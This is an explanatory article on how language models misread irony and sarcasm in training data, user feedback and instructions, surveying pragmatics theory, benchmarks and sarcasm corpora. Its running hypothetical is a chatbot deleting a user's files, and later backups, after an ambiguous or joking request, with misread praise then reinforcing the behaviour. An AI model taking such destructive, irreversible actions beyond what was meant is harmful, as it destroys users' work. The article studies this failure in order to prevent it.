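# When language models take jokes literally: recognising jest in training data, feedback and instructions

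## What jest is, and where it enters a model's training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from what people write and from how people judge the models' answers. People joke in both, by exaggerating, making things up for fun, and praising things they mean to criticise. A model that takes all of this literally will learn some of the wrong things.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to tidy a folder on their computer, and the chatbot deletes everything in it. The user replies, "Great job, you deleted my files."

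Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "Great job, you deleted my files." A reader who takes every word literally concludes that the files are gone and the user is pleased. A training process that interprets the message this way would teach the model to delete more files. A competent reader also concludes that the files are gone, but sees that the user wanted them, is annoyed, and thinks the chatbot should have known better. Only "great job" is ironic, since the chatbot did delete the files. A rule like "when somebody is being sarcastic, believe the opposite" therefore wouldn't correct the literal reading, because applying it to the whole sentence would also imply that the files were not deleted.

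A literal error is taking an utterance at face value when the speaker meant something else. Jest is used here as an umbrella term for the kinds of talk that invite this error. Irony is saying something other than what one means, often the opposite, and expecting the hearer to notice. Without that expectation, it would usually be a lie. Sarcasm is irony aimed at a target, usually as criticism. Hew, Tarighat and colleagues (2024), in *Examining structural and semantic predictors of announced sarcasm on r/AskReddit*, also treat sarcasm as a negative form of irony, but they note that some researchers use the two words interchangeably, so studies that seem to measure the same thing may report different numbers because they define it differently. Satire is invented or exaggerated content, often in the form of news or advice, that mocks something, such as a solemn report that a city council has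 voted to abolish Mondays. A user who writes that an update took nine hundred years is using playful exaggeration. Joking pretence is acting out something untrue for fun, with no criticism needed, as when a user claims to be emperor of the moon.

The subject includes some remarks that aren't funny. The user with the empty folder isn't joking in any ordinary sense, but a reader faces the same problem with that remark as with a joke. Situational irony falls outside the subject because it doesn't depend on anyone saying something they don't mean. A reference entry, *Irony*, gives the example of a rescuer who saves someone from drowning and then discovers that the person is their worst enemy.

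### What a hearer has to work out

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). People in conversation assume that the others are cooperating by following certain rules, which Grice called maxims: be relevant, give as much information as the purpose needs, don't say what you believe to be false. A speaker can break a maxim so openly that the hearer has no reason to suspect a slip or a deception. In Grice's example, X has betrayed A's secret to a business rival, A's audience knows this, and A says "X is a fine friend". The audience can see that A doesn't believe this, and knows that A expects them to see it. Unless the remark is pointless, A must mean something related to it, most obviously that X is not a fine friend.

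Grice also lists what the hearer relies on to work out what the speaker means: the conventional meaning of the words, the assumption of cooperation, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both parties have all of this and know or assume that they do. The last item is the most demanding. To understand the remark about the folder, the chatbot has to take into account that the user wanted the files, and also that the user thinks this is obvious to both of them.

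*Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers* (Mazzarella and Pouscoulous, 2023) illustrates a well-known difficulty with this account. Diana has recommended a restaurant to Nausicaa and Richard. The food is bad, and Nausicaa says to Richard, "The food is really succulent!" If Richard already knows what she thinks of the food, he learns nothing new by taking her to mean that it isn't succulent. If she wanted to inform him that she disliked it, she chose a strangely roundabout way to do so.

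On Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's echoic account, which dates from 1981, Nausicaa is echoing someone else's thought, in this case Diana's praise, to show how ridiculous she finds it. Richard has to work out whose thought she is echoing and recognise her dismissive attitude to it. The account also covers irony that has no opposite to recover, such as an ironic question. After the same lunch, Nausicaa might ask, "Did you remember to get their business card?" to mock the expectation that anyone would want to come back.

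Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig offered a rival theory in *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984). On their view, an ironic speaker pretends to be someone with poor judgement addressing an uninitiated audience, and intends the real audience to discover the pretence and, through it, the speaker's attitude. The hearer also has to recognise whom the pretence mocks. This fits the chatbot's case rather well. The user pretends to be someone foolish enough to be delighted by an empty folder, and a chatbot that replies "Glad I could help!" becomes the uninitiated audience being mocked.

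Mazzarella and Pouscoulous set aside the differences between these last two accounts, because both treat a derogatory attitude that the speaker leaves implicit as central to irony. (Grice said something close to this in later work.) For somebody cleaning training data, the difference between those two accounts and Grice's original version matters more. The original version treats irony as hidden negation, which would make it possible to correct ironic sentences by finding and negating them. That works for "great job", as long as only those two words are negated, but it doesn't work for the business card.

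Experiments support the idea that hearers look for an attitude and a target as well as a falsehood, though much of the evidence is indirect. Jorgensen and colleagues found in 1984 that when a speaker who had found her way said "We are definitely lost!", people were more likely to hear irony if somebody had said "We are getting lost!" earlier in the story. Katz and Pexman reported in 1997 that readers found the same statement more sarcastic from a comedian than from an English professor. A clash with the facts also helps hearers recognise irony, but Mazzarella and Pouscoulous argue that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, Diana may sincerely love food that Nausicaa finds inedible, so Nausicaa should not conclude that Diana is being ironic when she praises it.

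Children learn to recognise irony late. In the studies that Mazzarella and Pouscoulous review, younger children take an ironic remark for an honest mistake, older ones take it for a lie, and only after that do they see the irony. In one of those studies, nine-year-olds still tended to take irony for lying, and children didn't reliably tell the two apart until about thirteen. These findings don't imply that language models pass through the same stages, but they do show that there is more than one way to miss irony. If a user sarcastically praises a chatbot for deleting files, and it explains that deleting them was in fact a poor result, it has recognised that the praise is false but not that the user is being ironic.

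Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, argues that the Gricean tradition rests on assumptions specific to humans and fits predictive systems badly, and prefers probabilistic models of how speakers and hearers reason. This is a good reason not to treat a model's success at spotting irony as proof that it reasons through Grice's steps. It is a weaker objection to using Grice, or Sperber and Wilson, to describe what the user meant, because the user is human.

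### What writing leaves out

Speakers often signal that they are joking by stretching or stressing a syllable, delivering an enthusiastic sentence in a flat tone, or keeping a blank expression. Writing lacks these cues, so writers use capitals, emoticons and exclamation marks instead, with uneven success. Filik, Țurcan and colleagues (2015), in *Sarcasm and emoticons*, asked people to rate sarcastic and literal remarks and found that emoticons had more influence than punctuation on both comprehension and emotional effect. They also found that sarcastic criticism came across as less negative than literal criticism, and sarcastic praise as less positive than literal praise. If that holds for feedback to chatbots, "Great job, you deleted my files" is a somewhat milder complaint than "You ruined my work", and a system that turned the compliment into an equally strong complaint would overestimate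 how negative it was.

*Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger et al., 2005) reports five experiments showing that people tend to overestimate how well they communicate over e-mail. The last two suggest that this is because people struggle to get outside their own perspective. Writers "hear" a sentence in the tone they intended, but readers see only the words. This makes people less likely to flag their own jokes, since a writer who thinks the sarcasm is obvious has no reason to.

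People sometimes add a marker, an explicit sign of jest. On the discussion site Reddit, users end a sarcastic comment with "/s". Hew and colleagues analysed about 65,600 comments posted to one general-interest forum there between 2009 and 2016, half of them with the tag and half without. Exaggerated words and heavy punctuation barely predicted the tag. The word "yeah" was the strongest single predictor, and touchy subjects such as race, religion and politics also predicted it; a comment that touched on race had about twice the odds of carrying "/s", other features being equal. Hew and colleagues explain that people announce sarcasm where being taken literally could harm them socially. That is plausible, but the study compared tagged comments with untagged ones, so the result would look much the same if people were simply more sarcastic about race and politics. Either way, a collection of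 sarcasm built from such tags will lean towards politics and contain few remarks like the one about the folder.

Writing to strangers also lacks shared background. Even friends often misread each other's sarcasm in writing, and on a pseudonymous forum the writer may know nothing about the reader. A language model in training often has less to go on than the stranger on the forum. If the folder remark is cut out of its conversation, the reader still has the conventional meaning of the words, the first item on Grice's list, but loses most of the other items.

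Hew and colleagues cite estimates that irony occurs in up to 8% of everyday interactions and sarcasm in about 2% of online posts, rising to as much as 20% after heavy coverage of a scandal or disaster. A rate of 2% would be a minor problem if it were spread evenly, but jest clusters around particular events and topics, where it could make up a large part of the text a model is given.

### Where it enters training

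Jest can reach a model through web text, example answers, ratings, users' replies and instructions. What a literal error does depends on the route.

Web text enters at pretraining, when developers train a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. They adjust the network to give more probability to the token that came next. A forum post that says "Great job, you deleted my files" is one more string to predict. The network can predict it well without treating it as true, and may do better if it detects from the rest of the thread that the poster is furious. But the same procedure also teaches the network facts about the world, and nobody marks which sentences are meant to be believed.

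Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, each typically a request paired with the answer the developers want. The arithmetic is usually the same as in pretraining, but the examples now shape how the model itself answers, so it learns to make any jokes they contain. If someone writes "Done, I deleted everything!" as a funny example answer to "Please tidy my folder", the model is trained on those words without any sign that the writer was joking.

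In preference learning, developers train on human judgements of which response is better. Commonly a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The developers fit a reward model to many such choices, so that it gives each response a numerical score, and then adjust the language model to produce responses that score highly. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

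$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula allows for disagreement, so it can tolerate a single odd vote. But it ignores the reason for a vote, so somebody who picks the folder-emptying response because it made them laugh raises its score exactly as much as somebody who wanted an empty folder.

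Users' replies can also serve as training data. A developer may use implicit feedback, which means looking for approval or complaint in those replies without asking for a rating. The folder remark is most dangerous here because it opens with praise and directly follows the behaviour it seems to praise.

Instructions are slightly different because they reach the model while somebody is using it, and they change nothing permanent in the network unless a developer later trains on the conversation. When the model takes a joking instruction literally, the error shows up immediately as an action. For example, the same user might joke, "Go on, delete the backups as well," and the chatbot would delete them.

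### Three ways to get it wrong

The simplest failure is not recognising jest. For example, a model reads the remark about the folder and, when asked whether the user is happy, answers yes. Researchers can test for this directly, and most of the available measurements are of this failure.

A model can also recognise jest when asked and still learn from it literally. It recognises sarcasm in answer to a question, and an ordinary training update involves no such question. The update raises the probability of some text, or the score of some response, according to what the record contains. If a developer's software has filed the folder remark under praise, a model that would explain the remark perfectly can still come out of training more inclined to empty folders. A good result on a sarcasm test is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Few studies have trained a model on ironic feedback and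 measured the effect, so it is hard to say how often this happens in practice.

The opposite failure is to treat a sincere statement as a joke. A user who is about to sell a laptop might ask the chatbot to wipe it and then write "Great job, you deleted my files", using the same words sincerely. A system that had learned to distrust that sentence would miss an honest compliment, which does little harm. Dismissing a real complaint or cry for help because it was phrased flippantly would do more harm. Without better evidence about what the writer meant, any rule that makes a system quicker to suspect a joke will cause more of these errors, and a developer has to decide how many to accept in exchange for fewer jokes taken literally.

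## Testing whether a model recognises non-literal intent

The simplest way to find out whether a model takes the folder remark literally is to show it the remark and ask what the user meant. Psychologists test whether people understand irony in much the same way, and researchers have borrowed many of their questions to test language models.

### How a test question is built

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) compared seven models with 374 people on multiple-choice questions, most of them about speakers who don't mean quite what they say. In one of the irony questions, Stefan and Kim are fighting in the back of the car on a holiday, and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The reader has to pick what he wanted to convey. The right answer is that he doesn't want to listen to the children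 argue, and the literal answer is that he enjoys it. A third option, that he appreciates the air conditioning, fits the word "pleasant" but ignores the fight. The fourth, that he is remembering his wife's birthday, is unrelated to the scene.

*PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) sorts wrong answers of this kind into four types. Literal answers take the words at face value. Associative answers, like the air-conditioning one, pick up on a detail in the story but miss the speaker's intent. Non-sequiturs, like the birthday answer, are irrelevant. Wrong-pragmatic answers look beyond the literal meaning but draw the wrong inference. In one question, a woman on a date doesn't want the man to know her address, so she says she lives on the moon. Concluding that she is an alien is a literal error, and concluding that she is uneducated is a wrong-pragmatic one.

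The irony questions have no wrong-pragmatic option. A model might recognise that the father is being ironic but decide that he is teasing the children affectionately, and none of the four answers matches that reading. This gap matters for feedback, because a developer would like to know whether a model that recognises the sarcasm in "Great job, you deleted my files" also correctly interprets the complaint.

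The type of error a model makes is more informative than its score. Suppose two models each answer 70% of irony questions correctly, but the first model's mistakes are all literal readings, while the second's are scattered over the irrelevant options. If a developer used the first model to sort user feedback, its mistakes would nearly always be to read complaints as praise, and training on the result would steadily push the chatbot towards whatever annoyed people. The second model's mistakes would be closer to random noise, which a reward model can partly average out. The remedies differ too. A model that keeps choosing the literal answer has at least understood the sentence and may only need more context, whereas a model that chooses irrelevant answers is probably too weak for the job.

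### What the earlier tests found

Hu and colleagues gave each model the instructions, the story and the numbered options, and checked which number the model assigned the highest probability as the next token. They repeated this with the options in five different orders. The smallest models did no better than guessing. The largest beat chance on almost every type of question and sometimes did nearly as well as people, but they did worst on irony, humour and the open breaking of Grice's maxims. People mostly chose the right answer, occasionally the literal one and rarely anything else. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 followed the same pattern but chose the literal answer more often.

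The researchers also tested the remarks and questions without the stories. Performance fell most on irony, both for the models and for a new group of 30 people, as one would expect if "it is so pleasant here" contains no sign of irony by itself. When the researchers instead shuffled the words of each story into a random order, the models still did reasonably well on most types of question. That suggests that a model can sometimes get the answer from words such as "fighting" appearing near "pleasant", without following what happened. Some of the stories also state the characters' feelings. Chatbot users seldom say that they are annoyed, so a good score on these stories probably overstates how well a model would do on their messages.

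Ruis and colleagues, whose work Hu and colleagues describe, used a simpler format at about the same time. For example, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, Juan says he has to work, and the sentence ends with "which means" followed by yes or no. The model passes if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". The format is easy to score, but with only two possible answers, a wrong one could come from either a literal reading or confusion.

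In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave no answer options. They took twelve short stories, each with an ironic and a sincere version, asked whether the speaker believed what they had said, and had people score the written answers. Each model took the test fifteen times, seeing only one version of each story each time. GPT-4 did better than a group of 50 people, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B did worse. GPT-3.5 got all the sincere versions right and made its mistakes on the ironic ones, so it leaned towards taking people at their word. LLaMA2-70B made mistakes on both, so it was mostly failing to tell them apart. If the test had used only ironic stories, the two models would have seemed to have the same problem to different degrees.

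Another part of that study shows how a test without such controls can mislead. In the faux pas test, somebody unknowingly says something hurtful, such as insulting curtains that a friend has just bought, and the reader has to say whether the speaker knew. The correct answer is always no. LLaMA2-70B scored almost perfectly and beat the human participants. Strachan and colleagues then wrote new versions, including some in which the speaker evidently did know and some with no clue either way, and LLaMA2-70B's answers to those two kinds didn't differ reliably. It had apparently scored well because it was inclined to say "didn't know". An irony test in which every remark is ironic has the same flaw, because a model that treated everything as irony would get full marks.

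### Written scenarios and television dialogue

Since then, the strongest models have answered nearly all of the written scenarios correctly. PILAPS reuses irony questions from the collection Hu and colleagues drew on, and Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash answered 97% of them correctly in English. Some of the improvement may come from models having seen the collection, which has been public since 2023. Cao and colleagues wanted to know whether such high scores carry over to other languages and to conversations that weren't written as tests.

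They assembled 1,886 multiple-choice questions, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. In each language, 165 questions use written scenarios, 718 use brief exchanges in the yes-or-no style of Ruis and colleagues, and 60 use dialogue from a television comedy, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. Irony accounts for 25 of the written scenarios and 20 of the dialogues. Eight models answered every question under three wordings of the instructions, and ten native speakers of each language answered the dialogue questions. Guessing would give 25% correct answers on the irony questions. The actual percentages were as follows.

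| | English, written | English, dialogue | Chinese, written | Chinese, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 97 | 95 | 96 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80 | 85 | 81 | 78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77 | 50 | 76 | 85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65 | 48 | 63 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 53 | 35 | 53 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 | 47 | 53 | 33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51 | 35 | 43 | 42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Native speakers | – | 85 | – | 90 |

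The models differed widely. Gemini-3.5-Flash did better than the native speakers on dialogue in both languages, while Llama-3.3-70B got fewer than half of the English dialogues right. A developer therefore can't assume from Gemini-3.5-Flash's result that the cheapest model will understand irony well enough to filter feedback.

Averaged over irony, humour and broken maxims, every model did worse on dialogue than on the written scenarios in both languages. DeepSeek in English and Qwen3-32B in Chinese were exceptions for irony alone, but with only 20 questions, a gain of five points is a single question. The dialogues do seem to demand more. In one of them, a man with a stiff neck is asked whether he has considered massage and replies, "Yes, I relish the thought of a stranger covering my body with oil". No event contradicts him, as the quarrel in the back seat does in the written scenario. The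 reader has to notice that the phrasing is overdone and guess how this sort of man would feel about a massage.

Models also scored higher in the language their developers work in. Across all question types, the four models from American companies averaged 66% in English and 56% in Chinese, while the four from Chinese companies averaged 67% and 71%. Cao and colleagues suspect the mix of languages in the training data is the cause, but with four models in each group they can't separate its effect from other differences between the companies. Whatever the cause, an English test score is a poor guide to how a model will handle sarcasm in another language.

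On English dialogue, 54% of the models' irony errors were literal interpretations, against 45% of the native speakers' errors. In Chinese, the figures were 76% and 15%. The nine-point difference in English could easily be chance, because the native speakers made only about 30 errors between them. The Chinese comparison includes only 20 human errors, three of them literal, but the gap is so wide that chance is a poor explanation.

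Developers care most about how often a reader takes irony literally, which the share of errors that are literal can also obscure. Multiplying that share by the overall error rate gives the frequency. The models got 46% of the English dialogue questions wrong, and 54% of those errors were literal, so they chose the literal answer about 25% of the time. Native speakers chose it less than 7% of the time. In Chinese, the rates were about 36% for the models and 1.5% for the native speakers. By this measure, the difference between models and people is large in English too.

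But the pooled result mainly reflects the weak models. The four smallest, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, produced two-thirds of the 219 English irony errors, and Gemini-3.5-Flash produced 3. Even if all three were literal, Gemini-3.5-Flash chose the literal answer no more than 5% of the time, about as often as the native speakers did. The evidence for a literal bias is good for small and middling models, but the best model in the test made hardly any errors to classify.

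The human baseline comes from only twenty native speakers, all students at the University of Cambridge, who may be better or worse at recognising sitcom irony than the people who write to a chatbot. The scenes in each language come from a single series, with its own writers and running jokes. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes but kept the wording of the dialogue. Transcripts of *The Big Bang Theory* are easy to find online, so its scenes may have been in a model's training data.

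The labels on the wrong answers aren't fully reliable either. In the example of the man with the stiff neck, Cao and colleagues class the option that he would rather use a heating pad as a non-sequitur. A reader who understood the irony might still choose it.

Finally, they switched off or minimised built-in reasoning in the models that have it, to keep it from interfering with their prompting experiments. The scores for those models, including Gemini-3.5-Flash, therefore come from a way of answering that many users never see.

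### Prompting for the speaker's state of mind

In those experiments, each model first wrote some reasoning, then answered the question with that reasoning in its context. One kind of prompt asked it to think step by step. The other, called theory-of-mind prompting, asked about the speaker's thoughts, feelings or true intention. The results below cover all question types with labelled wrong answers, so they describe non-literal language in general, not just irony. Each cell gives the percentage of errors that were literal, followed by the percentage of right answers.

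| | No reasoning prompt | Step by step | Speaker's state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, written | 78.9 / 73.5 | 80.4 / 74.6 | 73.1 / 76.2 |
| Chinese, written | 66.0 / 68.8 | 67.0 / 68.4 | 60.4 / 70.7 |
| English, dialogue | 52.4 / 49.6 | 54.7 / 48.3 | 50.7 / 52.9 |
| Chinese, dialogue | 47.0 / 47.9 | 50.9 / 49.4 | 46.2 / 53.8 |

Asking about the speaker's state of mind lowered the literal share in all four rows, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it in all four. Nobody has tested why, but the wording of the prompts may be part of the reason. Of the three state-of-mind prompts, the one that produced the most right answers asked what the speaker thinks or wants "beyond the literal meaning of what is said". This gives the model a strong hint that the literal answer is wrong. The hint is nearly always correct in PILAPS, because the test has no sincere versions of its ironic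 remarks. If a developer used the same wording in a system for reading real feedback, the system might misread sincere compliments as ironic.

The step-by-step prompts contained no such hint. One told the model to attend to every detail and then weigh each option in turn. Cao and colleagues suggest that models tend to choose literal options because these overlap so much in meaning with the remark itself. If they are right, a model that begins by spelling out what the speaker said may become more likely to choose the literal option. This is a guess, and the increases it would explain are small, between one and four points.

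A model's literal share can fall without its understanding improving, because the share counts only wrong answers and the model may have swapped one kind of mistake for another. On the Chinese written scenarios, the state-of-mind prompts removed roughly three literal errors per hundred answers and added about one error of another kind. These figures are approximate because the published shares are averages over question types. With the folder remark, a model told to look for a hidden meaning might drop the idea that the user is pleased and conclude that the user is testing it, or is joking about having wanted the files. It would no longer be taking the remark literally, but it still wouldn't apologise.

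The share can also mislead in the other direction. On Chinese dialogue, step-by-step prompting raised the literal share by four points but also produced more right answers, because it reduced only the other kinds of error. The state-of-mind prompts hardly changed the literal share there but produced the biggest gain in right answers in the table, because they reduced all kinds of error in roughly equal proportion.

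The strongest model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, did slightly worse on average across all tasks with either kind of reasoning prompt than with none, in both languages. Results also depended more on the exact wording with either kind than without. A developer would do well to test several versions of any such prompt on the intended model.

### Degrees of meaning and replies without words

A multiple-choice question allows only one correct reading, fixed in advance, but people often disagree about borderline jokes, and their disagreement is useful information. *On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of variation with a party game. One player sees a number between 0 and 100 on a scale such as hot to cold and gives a clue, and another player guesses the number. When the clue for 70 was "early winter", people's guesses averaged 76. The largest models guessed almost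 as accurately as people, even without step-by-step prompting. But their guesses varied less than people's, so a model could match the average reader and still miss how much readers differ.

The game doesn't involve irony, so it is only indirect evidence about jest. If the same thing happens with sarcasm, a model may confidently call a comment sarcastic when people would split six to four. One way to test this would be to ask the model what share of readers would take the comment as sarcastic, then compare its answer with an actual count.

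Users also reply to chatbots with an eye-rolling emoji or a row of dots. Eo and Lim (2026), in *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, tested fifteen models on conversations in which the second person answers only with silence, an emoji or a described gesture. When the answer was indirect but in words, most of the models interpreted it correctly around 90% of the time or more. When the answer had no words, Llama-70B's accuracy fell from 96% to 70% and GPT-4o's from 82% to 46%, while people's fell only from 99% to 91%. Silence was the hardest to interpret, with an average accuracy of 45%.

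Most of the errors were literal or vague, though counting the vague answers as errors is a little unfair to the models. A typical vague option was that one person asks a question and the other doesn't respond, which is true but misses the point. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and showing them a few worked examples improved their answers considerably, so newer models may well do better. Still, a developer who tests only on sentences wouldn't learn how a model handles this kind of reply, which a user who has just lost a folder could easily send.

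### Understanding a joke and sharing the taste for it

Humour tests are harder to interpret than irony tests, because a model can fail a humour test either by misunderstanding the joke or by rating it as unfunny. Only the first kind of failure matters when the aim is to stop models from learning jokes as sincere statements. A system that filters training data has to recognise that a comment is a joke, whether or not it rates the joke as funny.

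The humour questions in PILAPS mix the two. The model sees a joke without its last line and picks the ending. For the television dialogues, the right answer is the scriptwriters' line. In one, a character who is told to look on the bright side after a break-up asks what the bright side is, and the scripted reply is that Comic-Con is only nine months away. Native speakers picked the scripted line just 66% of the time, probably in part because some thought another ending worked as well.

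Asking a model to explain a joke is a cleaner test of understanding. For *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) collected 600 jokes, had eight models explain each one, and scored the explanations for accuracy and completeness. Nearly all the models did best on puns that use one word with two meanings. Puns that depend on two words sounding alike were harder, presumably because spelling is a poor guide to sound. None of the models could reliably explain every type of joke, including topical ones, which require knowledge of news and celebrities. They left things out more often than they got things wrong. Most of these models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still useful because an explanation shows what the model failed to understand.

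*Drivel-ology* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studies a stranger kind of joke, which it calls "nonsense with depth". Its example is a person who admires Che Guevara's anti-capitalist spirit so deeply that they bought all his merchandise. Readers can't find the point by negating the sentence, because it mocks activism that consists of shopping, whether or not the speaker admires Guevara. Wang and colleagues collected more than 1,200 examples in six languages and gave models several tasks, including telling layered nonsense from plain nonsense and ordinary sentences. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the seven models in the main comparison, did this correctly 82% of the time, and the weakest, Llama-3-8B, 58%.

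In another task, the models had to pick the right explanation out of five, and all of them scored between 77% and 87%. When Wang and colleagues added "none of the above" to the options, Llama-3-8B dropped from 77% to under 2%, and DeepSeek-V3 from 87% to 16%. Guessing among six options would give about 17%, so a lack of understanding alone can't explain Llama-3-8B's score. Something about the extra option must have made it systematically favour a wrong answer. The harder version therefore probably measures how models react to "none of the above" at least as much as it measures their understanding of nonsense. Larger Qwen3 models did much better, with scores rising from 6% at 4 billion parameters to 46% at 14 billion. Wang and colleagues couldn't afford to test the stronger models of the day.

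*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models share people's taste in jokes. It uses records from an online version of the party game Cards Against Humanity, in which a player sees a prompt and picks the funniest of ten cards to complete it. The researchers gave 4,947 of these rounds to five leading models, twice each, with the cards in a different order each time. The models chose the same card as the human player in 13% to 18% of rounds. Picking at random would have matched 10%, and picking the card most popular with players in general, regardless of the prompt, would have matched 19%.

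The models agreed with one another far more often, in 21% to 45% of rounds. Some of that agreement arose because all five favoured certain positions in the list and four chose bodily humour much more often than people did. For three of the models, Fettach and colleagues correctly predicted the choice in more than a third of rounds from the cards' position and topic alone, without the prompt.

These results don't show that models fail to understand the jokes. Each round records one person's choice, and nobody knows how often a second person would have picked the same card. If two people typically agree in 20% of rounds, a model that matches the recorded choice in 18% is doing about as well as anyone could. The study gives developers a reason not to replace human judges of what is funny with a model, but much less reason to doubt that a model can tell the cards are jokes.

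### Testing one's own model

A developer who wants to use a model to read feedback, label data or follow instructions can test it by borrowing the best methods from these studies. The questions should come from the kind of text the model will handle and include the surrounding conversation, since accuracy on irony falls most when context is removed. For the folder remark, the options might be that the user is annoyed about losing files they needed (right), is pleased (literal), is joking and doesn't mind (non-literal but wrong), or wants to know how to create a folder (irrelevant). The published irony questions lack an option like the third. The developer should keep the questions off the internet, or later models may learn the answers.

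Every ironic item needs a sincere twin that uses the same words. For the folder remark, the twin is the message from the user who wanted the laptop wiped before selling it. The model gets credit only if it reads both versions correctly, so it can't pass by taking every message literally or by taking none literally. If writing a twin for every item is too much work, including some sincere items is still far better than including none. In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, Brglez and Vintar (2025) adapted a 300-question test into Slovene, and a fifth of its questions involve speakers who mean exactly what they say.

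Wrongly flagging sincere messages matters even more in use than in the test, because most messages are sincere. If 2% of online posts are sarcastic, as estimated, a model that catches 95% of the sarcasm and wrongly flags 5% of everything else would flag 190 sarcastic messages and 490 sincere ones out of 10,000. Nearly three-quarters of the messages it flagged would be sincere. A test with only ironic items would miss this problem, because it would measure only the 95% detection rate.

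People should answer the questions before any model does. Brglez and Vintar collected at least six human answers to each of their questions, partly to check that the questions made sense. When people disagree, it is better to record the disagreement than to force a single answer. Brglez and Vintar also found that machine translation ruined many items, so a developer who works in several languages should have native speakers rewrite the questions or, better, start from material originally written in each language.

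The developer should then test the model in the configuration people will use, with reasoning switched on if it will be on in practice. The developer should shuffle the answer options, try several wordings of the instructions, and repeat the test with the context removed. If the score barely falls without the context, the model is getting its answers from the wording of the remarks or the options, and the test is too easy. The developer should also have the model reply to some of the messages without options, because the reply is what matters, and a model that picks "the user is annoyed" from a list may still write "Glad I could help!"

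The number of items deserves some thought. If a model answers a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of that score is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model scores 90% on 20 questions, the standard error is nearly 7 points, so the true figure could plausibly be 13 points away. With 200 questions, that margin shrinks to about 4 points. Asking the same 20 questions in three wordings is less informative than asking 60 different questions, because a model that misreads a remark in one wording will tend to misread it in the others.

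The developer should report three figures for each model: how often it took irony literally, how often it recognised irony but misunderstood the point, and how often it mistook a sincere remark for a joke. Each figure should be a share of all the relevant answers, not just of the errors. Otherwise, an excellent model whose only three mistakes were literal readings would look more literal-minded than a poor one with forty mistakes of every kind.

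## Labelling sarcasm and detecting it automatically

A developer can't write four answer options for every message in a log of ten million. Sorting that much text takes a detector, a program that marks each text as sarcastic or not. The developer can train a small model to do this or prompt a large one. Both approaches need examples with known answers, if only to check the results, and it is hard to decide who can label those examples correctly.

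A sarcasm label can record whether the writer meant a text as sarcastic (the intended label) or whether a reader took it that way (the perceived label). The two would usually match for "Great job, you deleted my files". For "Thanks, that was quick", sent after a forty-minute wait, they would probably match only if the reader knew about the wait.

### Markers that writers add

The easiest sarcasm labels to collect come from writers who mark their own sarcasm. *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli, 2017) presents SARC, a corpus of 533 million Reddit comments from 2009 to 2017, of which 1.34 million, or 0.25%, ended in "/s". It includes only comments by people who had already used the marker by the month they wrote the comment, so that a missing "/s" couldn't just mean that the writer didn't know about it. It also leaves out replies to sarcastic comments,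 because people often join in a joke without marking their own replies.

The three researchers then checked 500 marked and 500 unmarked comments by hand, with the conversation in view. In 1% of the marked comments, "/s" wasn't being used as a marker, and 2% of the unmarked comments were clearly sarcastic. Because unmarked comments outnumber marked ones by about 400 to one, that 2% comes to more than 10 million sarcastic comments without a marker, against 1.3 million with one. Only about one sarcastic comment in nine is therefore marked. This estimate is rough because it rests on ten comments in a sample of 500, and anything from one in five to one in fifteen is plausible.

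Comments marked "/s" also aren't typical of sarcastic comments in general because, as Khodak and colleagues point out, people often leave the marker out when they think the sarcasm is obvious. A detector trained on these labels is therefore given many blatantly sarcastic comments labelled as sincere. In a simple model that Khodak and colleagues trained on words and word pairs, "obviously", "clearly" and "totally" predicted sarcasm, while "lol", "lmao" and smileys predicted its absence. Perhaps people who write "lol" feel they have already signalled the joke, in which case the model was partly learning when people type "/s".

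Hashtags such as #sarcasm can also label sarcastic tweets, but they have more problems than Reddit's sarcasm markers. In a sample from July 2014, about 0.9% of Reddit authors used a sarcasm marker, compared with 0.002% of Twitter authors. A hashtag can also be part of the sentence, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!", an example from *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019). Oprea and Magdy also examined an older dataset whose creators had removed the sarcasm hashtags and asked annotators to judge the tweets. The annotators had judged 58% of the tweets that originally had a sarcasm hashtag to be sincere. Some of those tweets may only have been about sarcasm, while others were probably sarcastic but the annotators couldn't tell without the hashtag.

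### Asking readers, and asking writers afterwards

Outside annotators can label text that nobody has marked for sarcasm. Usually several people read each item and the majority decides. The resulting label reflects how readers perceived the text, and Oprea and Magdy wanted to know how far this departs from what the writer intended.

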